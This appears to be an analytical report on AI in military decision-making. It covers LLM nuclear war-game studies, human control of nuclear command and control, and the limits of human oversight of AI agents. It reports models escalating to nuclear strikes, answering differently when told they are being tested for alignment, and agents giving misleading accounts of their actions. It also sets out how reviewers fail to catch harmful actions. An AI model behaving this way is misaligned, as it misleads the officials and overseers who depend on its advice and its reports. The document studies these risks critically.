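On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that Payne described in words. He scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models the scores. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory roughly in proportion to the difference in scores,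 and a large enough lead won the game.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached 850, the score for a threat to destroy major cities. The 95% figure may overstate nuclear use, because it also counts models that went straight to threatening cities. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

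All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's simulations. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents. Payne's software gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme, and this happened to two of GPT-5.2's choices. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, takes its title from this ratio. But the ratio doesn't indicate the real risk of accidents, because Payne set the accident rate himself.

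Nuclear use was common across games but occurred on few turns. An appendix counts only 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%. Opponents de-escalated after only four of the 28, or 14%, although Payne's main text puts the rate at 18%.

Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne describes this as never choosing accommodation or withdrawal. The mildest option they chose, 45 times in total, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. For a country that had advanced, this was a kind of retreat, so the models could back off without conceding anything.

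GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak score rose from 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

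The deadline might not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were warned that the government could be overthrown. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5.2's restraint depended heavily on the situation, so a test in calm conditions would not have shown how it behaved in desperate ones.

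The games also tested how well the models predicted their opponents' next actions. Claude's predictions were within 50 points 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. But some errors came at critical moments. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and wrongly took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

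The models also misjudged accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The software told the affected model, but not its opponent, that the escalation was unintended. The prompts invited the affected model to consider explaining this to the other side, but no model ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A real adviser that mistook accidents for deliberate acts would make leaders overestimate the enemy's hostility.

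### Other experiments, other answers

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter recount that every model escalated at first, and that some escalations were sudden and unpredictable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear escalation was rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

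The benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026 is much larger, with 151 scenarios written by specialists, about half of them on crisis escalation, and roughly 380,000 answers from eight models. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. The share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were for threats, and recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of every model's answers.

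The models' choices varied greatly with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some countries' real doctrines threaten early nuclear use, so this difference is not necessarily a bias.

The models often gave inconsistent answers. The team asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question a minute apart might therefore get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

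Touchent (2026) varied the language of the prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Nine models advised a country, Alpha, on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack guaranteed victory and could not be retaliated against. Touchent ran each situation 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, the rates were 93% and 17%. When Alpha was losing, they were 97% and 90%, so language made little difference.

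Using a language other than English could lower or raise the launch rate. When Alpha was ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and 100% of French and Portuguese runs. Five of the nine models launched at least two-thirds of the time in every situation and language.

The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt with Alpha ahead, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. A Claude model translated the prompts, which could have distorted the main results, but this comparison used the same English text. Without any instruction about reasoning, the launch rate on the English prompt was 40%, so one sentence asking the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

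GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 experiments, with very different results. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In the benchmark by Jensen's team, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers. Payne's percentages count whole games, so they are not directly comparable with the others. But Touchent and Jensen's team both asked for a single decision and got nearly opposite answers. A single experiment therefore cannot establish how often a model "recommends nuclear war".

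### Whether users can restrain a model

If small changes to a prompt have such large effects, officials might be able to use them to make a model more careful. Elbaum and Panter tested two adjustments in a version of the 2024 game with eight countries, using a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Separately, asking the model to think about ways of reducing risk before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, which had already been rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

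The experiment shows that simple instructions can help, but it does not support such a broad conclusion. Elbaum and Panter tested one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that did nothing would have scored very well. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which is useful only if that answer is good.

Instructions can also make a model more likely to recommend force. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options rose by eight percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about four. A frightened official might well put such sentences in a prompt.

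A model's answers can also change when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war, and varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were newer than any in the other experiments. Adding one sentence that presented the question as a test of alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 21 to 7, and every model became less willing. Without that sentence, the chance of success mattered most in the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties mattered most in the ratings of 12. This does not prove that the models were being deceptive, but a model may appear less willing to start a war when a ministry tells it that it is being tested for safety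 than when officials later consult it.

### How far the results apply to governments

None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or its successor, and the OpenAI models Payne used are at least two generations old. A new model can behave very differently from its predecessor, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests for overstepping, so the rates of nuclear use are a poor guide to current systems. The sensitivity to framing seems more likely to persist, since Chupilkin found it in all 20 of his models, including the newer ones.

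The games also rewarded aggression. In Payne's, the more extreme action gained territory, and an all-out attack could win unless both sides launched at once. Threats against cities gained little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a model had a reason to use one to make its threats effective. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move in his game, which he presented as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked about nuclear strikes directly. A model that launches under these rules may just be following its instructions. But the rules cannot explain the differences between models. When the game was played in English and Alpha was level or ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did.

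People escalate in simulations too, and some groups of officers and officials launched nuclear attacks in the war games described earlier. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis simulations, including ones about Taiwan and Greenland. When a simulation had a second round, both the students and the models generally chose more severe actions in that round. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second, so they are poor substitutes for human players as a crisis develops.

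Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team had no human players to compare with their models. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is a poor baseline for the 95% figure because real leaders were not playing for points. A fair comparison would have experienced officials play Payne's game under the same rules.

A simulation can be useful even if it predicts badly. Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that AI simulations could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control and make them question their assumptions. For instance, if a model misreads an accident as an attack, planners can check whether their own procedures would catch the same mistake. This use requires much less of the model than advising on a live crisis.

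### What a ministry would need to measure

A defence ministry would have to test the exact system its staff will use, including its instructions, documents and tools, and test it again after every update. Each of the adviser's tasks needs its own measure:

- **Summaries.** Testers can plant important facts in a large file of reports and count how many the model keeps.
- **Forecasts.** The ministry can compare the model's probabilities with what happens. Events to which it gives a 70% chance should occur about 70% of the time. Nuclear crises are too rare for this, but missile tests and military exercises are not.
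- **Recommendations.** There is often no correct answer, so the ministry should check whether the advice is stable when testers repeat the question, reorder the options, change the language or add a deadline. Some of these tests should give no hint that they are tests.

Testers need many runs to find advice that a model rarely gives. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, testers who run it five times will miss that advice about a third of the time, and they need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recommends the threat 2% of the time, they need about 150 runs for the same chance.

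The ministry also needs to know how the advice affects the people who receive it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with an AI model, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations did not differ. Asking officials whether they trust a model is therefore a poor way to measure its influence. The result also does not show that officials would ignore a model's advice in a war, when they would have less time and might defer to it.

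A better test would give all the officials the same crisis and let a randomly chosen half use the model. Suppose 15% of officials choose a nuclear threat without the model and 30% choose one with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the ministry would need about 120 officials in each group. Testing that many is impractical with two-hour exercises but feasible with short written scenarios.

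Finally, the ministry should set a passing standard before it sees the results. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much inconsistency is acceptable. A ministry might, for example, bar a model from ranking options if it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to more than 5% of crisis questions. All eight models in the benchmark would fail, since even the most consistent one did so on 13%.

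## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

Armed forces that consult AI models still leave the final decision to a person, and several governments have promised always to do so for nuclear weapons. This usually means keeping a human in the loop, so that a system cannot act until a person approves the action. A person must then authorise any launch, but software may still control the warnings, analysis and options that person receives.

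The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system had this weakness long before modern AI. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checked its link to the leadership, before it passed launch authority to an underground bunker. An officer there made the final decision, but the system had already determined the two most important facts, and the officer would have had little chance of checking them.

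### From sensor to order

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take 15 minutes or less. Governments keep their exact procedures secret. On commonly published estimates, the American response to a land-based missile would go roughly like this:

1. Detection, in the first minute or two. Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radar can confirm the launch several minutes later. AI could help to distinguish missiles from sunlight, fires and sensor faults.
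2. Assessment, in the next two or three minutes. Warning crews judge whether the signal is genuine. AI could combine data from many sensors with intelligence reports and estimate the chance of an attack.
3. Briefing and decision, in perhaps six to ten minutes. Officers describe the attack and the options to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. AI could write the summary, predict the enemy's next move or rank the options.
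4. Execution, in a few minutes for land-based missiles and longer for submarines. Crews check that the order is authentic and launch. AI could help to validate the order or, if a government allowed it, fire the weapons.

Leaders are pressed to decide quickly mainly because they want to launch land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. A president who trusts that nuclear-armed submarines will survive an attack can wait to see whether any warheads detonate before deciding whether to retaliate.

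AI has already entered the earlier stages, though it is hard to tell how far. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission because it helps to interpret huge streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be true, because software that analyses intelligence for the whole military can influence a nuclear decision even if it is not installed in a nuclear system.

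### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a warning system classifies 100 million events, such as flashes seen by a satellite, and 1 in 100,000 is an attack. The system misses 0.1% of attacks and mistakes 0.1% of harmless events for attacks. It detects 999 of the 1,000 attacks but also raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its 100,998 alarms are true. An official who hears that the system is 99.9% accurate could easily assume that an alarm is 99.9% likely to be true.

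These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same difficulty. So far, every warning of a nuclear attack on a nuclear power has been false.

In a severe crisis where 1 in 1,000 events was an attack, the same alarm would have an even chance of being true. Even without a crisis, a second alarm from another sensor would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to about 91%, if that sensor had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But if one AI model processes the data from both sensors, a single mistake could produce both alarms, and the second would add almost no evidence of an attack.

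On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz think the Soviet leadership might have retaliated immediately if he had reported one. His superiors might also have had doubts, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

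Petrov's success is weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. In the invented example, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, but would also ignore a real attack. Petrov's reasoning makes his case more impressive. By his later account, the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He also distrusted the system because it was new. He was using knowledge about how wars start and how machines fail, which the system did not use.

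Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. If software had done his job, the Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision, but they would have received the alarm without his doubts. A promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons doesn't ensure that a person will also do a job like Petrov's.

People can also build their own mistakes into a machine. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. People were involved at every stage, but officials gave the program selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz report that this bias contributed to another scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

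### Whether AI would improve the warning

AI could reduce the number of false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Checking for broken sensors is promising because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

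In the example, suppose AI cuts false alarms by 90% and still detects 999 attacks. About 9% of alarms would then be true instead of 1%, which is a big improvement, but ten in eleven would still be false. An alert officer using the old system could raise the share of true alarms reaching the leadership by about as much, to 9%, by catching nine in ten false alarms, even if the officer wrongly dismissed one in 20 real ones. Together, the AI and the officer would raise the share to about 49%, as long as the officer is just as good at catching the false alarms that the AI misses.

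That last condition may fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. If the officer comes to trust the improved system and passes on every alarm, the figure falls back to 9%, and the government is no safer than it was with the old system and an alert officer.

Better detection would not prevent every false alarm, even if there were real attacks to train it on. In 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket off Norway, which turned out to be carrying scientific instruments. A perfect missile detector would have raised the same alarm. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context, which an AI system may lack.

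If faster software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president would gain two minutes to think. But military staff might use those minutes to consider more elaborate options, or planners might shorten the whole procedure. The Arms Control Association warns that the faster pace AI allows could weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and decisions. A government can also give its leaders more time without AI by making sure it never needs to launch before the first explosion.

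### What governments have promised

The best-known promise is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes its commitment to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also quotes a wider pledge from France and Britain, which covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" their decisions. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had used almost the same words.

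American law is narrower than that review. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking that orders are genuine and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure.

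The texts cover different parts of the chain:

| Text | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, analysis, options and execution |
| French and British pledge | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Which actions are critical |
| US law, fiscal year 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | How far AI may shape what the president knows |
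| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | What counts as control |

Suppose software estimates a 97% chance of an attack and recommends one of three responses. The president has four minutes left and approves the recommendation. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. It might also satisfy the others, because none of them specifies how long the president must have or requires anyone to examine the original sensor data or check the warning without AI. But human control of the whole system cannot mean that people do everything themselves, since existing warning systems are already partly automated.

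The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out AI systems that initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear power opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

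These votes do not show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch their weapons. France and Britain voted against a principle much like their own pledge, which suggests that they objected to something else, perhaps to outsiders telling them how to run their forces. The American delegation opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It may have had the same worry about this one. In any case, General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

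Perry World House observed in November 2026 that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. A US Senate bill would go further than current law by forbidding the Defense Department to use AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill would not restrict the use of AI for warning and analysis.

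### Why a leader might give up control

Most countries have reason to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons, since nobody wants to start a nuclear war by accident. But a leader might make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up control. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that they must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

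Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All of them first saw a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use. In one version, President Putin then threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or aircraft. In another, he added that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected such an attack.

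In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 11% to 20%. The wording may have exaggerated these effects, because participants were told either that a computer would make the final decision or that Putin would, and the second statement hinted that he might change his mind. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, omitted both statements. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

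The third experiment, with 117 Members of Parliament, had nearly the opposite result. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% with or without automation, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation.

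All three experiments found some advantage for automated threats, but not always the same one. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That claim fits the first experiment but overstates the results of the other two. In their original paper, they conclude that the MPs' result makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

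The scenario also made automation look easier to exploit than it would be. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real leader would have to prove this to an enemy who might suspect a hidden override, and the proof could reveal military secrets. The leader would also risk accidental launches. If the warning system in the earlier example launched a weapon at every alarm, there would be about 100 mistaken launches for each real attack. In the first experiment, the public thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation, but the MPs' answers showed no significant difference. If other leaders think as the MPs did, fear of accidents may not deter them from automating.

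Schwartz and Horowitz summarise an argument by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States may need its own version of Dead Hand because stealthy and hypersonic weapons leave so little time to respond. Such a system would ensure retaliation even if an attack destroyed the command network. The problem is serious, but submarines and backup communications can also preserve the ability to retaliate, without requiring a computer to decide that a war has begun.

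### Making human control operational

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. This is the right task because existing texts specify little. A useful safeguard would be a rule specific enough that a warning crew could follow or break it. For instance, governments could require one warning channel that uses no AI, forbid the same model from both assessing an attack and ranking the responses, or guarantee the president a minimum number of minutes without new recommendations.

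Such rules would be hard to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command system. A minimum decision time could also be impossible to honour if a submarine launched a missile from close to the coast. Rules that covered only nuclear systems would miss the general intelligence software whose reports also reach the president.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants them to cover AI in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations too. She argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave as designed and that engineers can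 test them adequately, which may no longer be true.

A review could measure what the people in the chain contribute. Reviewers could give warning crews a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms, with AI assistance in only some sessions, and count each kind of mistake. If crews caught 90% of false alarms without AI and 80% with it, reviewers would need about 200 false alarms in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Crews who know they are in a drill may be more sceptical than usual, so reviewers should hold some drills without notice, on equipment that cannot pass an alarm to the leadership.

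Reviews also have weaknesses. Williams notes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so qualified reviewers will be scarce. A review's findings could also go out of date when a supplier updates a model, unless the government repeats the tests each time. Because the results would be secret, a review could make a country's own forces safer without reassuring its rivals.

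Publishing the standards but not the results would partly solve this last problem. Perry World House points out that because AI has commercial origins, some of the standards and testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing classified programmes. American and Chinese officials could then at least compare what each means by human control, even if neither could check that the other was practising it.

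## Human oversight of systems that outperform their overseers

Very few people can order the use of nuclear weapons, so a government can design the whole procedure around those people. Most AI systems make too many decisions for any official to approve one by one. For these systems, governments promise human oversight, meaning that people can understand, check, correct and stop them. Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee oversight, because an official can approve 500 actions a day without reading them.

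Suppose a tax authority uses AI agents to answer letters, correct records and freeze the accounts of suspected fraudsters. Its staff need five things to oversee the agents effectively:

- Information: they can see what the agents did and on what evidence.
- Understanding: they can tell a good decision from a bad one.
- Time: they can finish checking before a mistake does serious harm.
- Authority: they can reject or reverse a decision without suffering for it.
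- Independence: they have evidence that does not come from the agents, and nothing to gain by approving.

All five are necessary. For example, an official can help a taxpayer whose account was wrongly frozen only if the official learns of the mistake and is able to unfreeze the account.

### How the conditions fail

Overseers often have plenty of information, but in a form they can't use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an overseer trying to follow an agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other software, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Agents may also give misleading accounts of what they did, so their summaries are not a safe substitute for the full record.

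A system is harder to understand when it is better at the job than the person checking it. This does not always matter, because checking can be much easier than doing. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, and a clerk can check that a tax bill adds up. But nobody can check by arithmetic whether an odd pattern of payments is fraud. Overseers may also lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are worse prepared when it fails.

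Fast agents leave reviewers little time to check each action. An agent that acts once a second completes 120 actions while a reviewer spends two minutes on one. An authority could make its agents wait for approval, but it would lose much of the speed it bought them for. Frequent requests also lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

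A system's success can undermine its overseers' authority. Suppose the agents are right 99% of the time, and a clerk spots 60% of their mistakes but also objects to 5% of their good decisions. In every 1,000 decisions, the clerk will overrule six bad ones and about 50 good ones. A manager who sees those figures may well tell the clerk to stop interfering, even if the six mistakes would have done more harm than the 50 delays. (Whether a government can order a private developer to halt its system is a separate, legal question.)

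Overseers lose their independence when they treat a machine's output as evidence of its own accuracy. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* recounts the case of Angela Lipps, whom police in Tennessee arrested in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She was in jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges. The police and prosecutors had the legal authority and more than five months to check the link, so lack of time or power does not explain the mistake.

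### What reviewers can catch

Suppose the tax authority's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Reviewers check 1% of all actions at random and recognise 60% of the harmful ones they see. They have a 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 chance of catching any particular harmful action, so their chance of catching at least one that day is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^100 ≈ 45%.

If the harmful actions become subtler and the reviewers recognise only a tenth of them, the chance falls to about 10%.

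Even this modest protection requires many reviewers. At two minutes per action, checking 10,000 actions takes 333 hours, or a day's work for about 42 people. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful action, the authority would need about 205 reviewers if they recognised 60% of the harmful actions they checked, and about 1,230 if they recognised 10%. Either way, they would catch only about three of the 100 harmful actions on an average day.

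Random checks are much better at revealing a persistent problem than at preventing a single disaster. Reviewers who recognise only a tenth of harmful actions still have about a 50% chance of finding one within a week, and one discovery may lead them to the rest. But if just one of the 100 harmful actions would be catastrophic, even the better reviewers have only a 0.6% chance of stopping it.

An agency cannot work out how many reviewers it needs from a system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%. The paper also cites a survey of 86 systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many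 organisations therefore still keep their agents slow enough for people to follow, but they will be under pressure to stop doing so as agents become able to work alone for a week.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

The recognition rates above are invented. Research on automation bias gives some idea of how real overseers perform.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from pictures. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which could be wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI, and fell to 16% among those with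 the most. A short course on AI might therefore make officials trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. Some of the advice was right, though, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 members of the public who were also young and had attended university. When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets also relied more on advisers described as thoroughly tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested ones. This is encouraging evidence that training helps, but it isn't proof, because the cadets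 volunteered, the public had taken part three years earlier, and nobody was tired or under fire.

Overseers can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer. The cadet figure is a share of 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce.

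*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that researchers gave to people because an AI model was unsure of its answers. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but made no clear difference on those it got wrong. People who saw the model's answers directly adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Human judgement therefore added least on the questions the model got wrong, where the researchers most needed it.

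In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes silently defective in a way that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran routine checks that could not have exposed the fault. An agency will therefore learn little about its overseers' actual control by asking whether they feel in control.

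Reliable systems seem to make people less careful. In interviews before the experiment, one user told Dissanayake's team, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for AI agents, they will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but people will catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

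Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness across the field, where research is mainly controlled experiments and theory, with little study of how people oversee AI at work. Professionals might be more careful when mistakes have consequences, or less careful after months of approving good work.

### What European law requires

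The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to an online guide's *Article 14*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to one group of these systems and from 2 August 2028 to another. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

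- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The first and third items depend on overseers getting the information and understanding they need, which nobody may be able to supply reliably for the most capable models. The last two cover authority. Article 14 doesn't limit how many cases a person may handle in an hour, so an overloaded reviewer could have every ability on the list but no time to use them. The duty on automation bias is also weak, because reviewers who know about the bias can still show it.

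Independent human checks are required mainly for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national law may waive the second check where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to someone losing their freedom.

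Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for automation bias between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. The division matters because each controls different causes. A provider can design a screen that shows the evidence before the AI's conclusion, but only the organisation can give its staff enough time to read the evidence.

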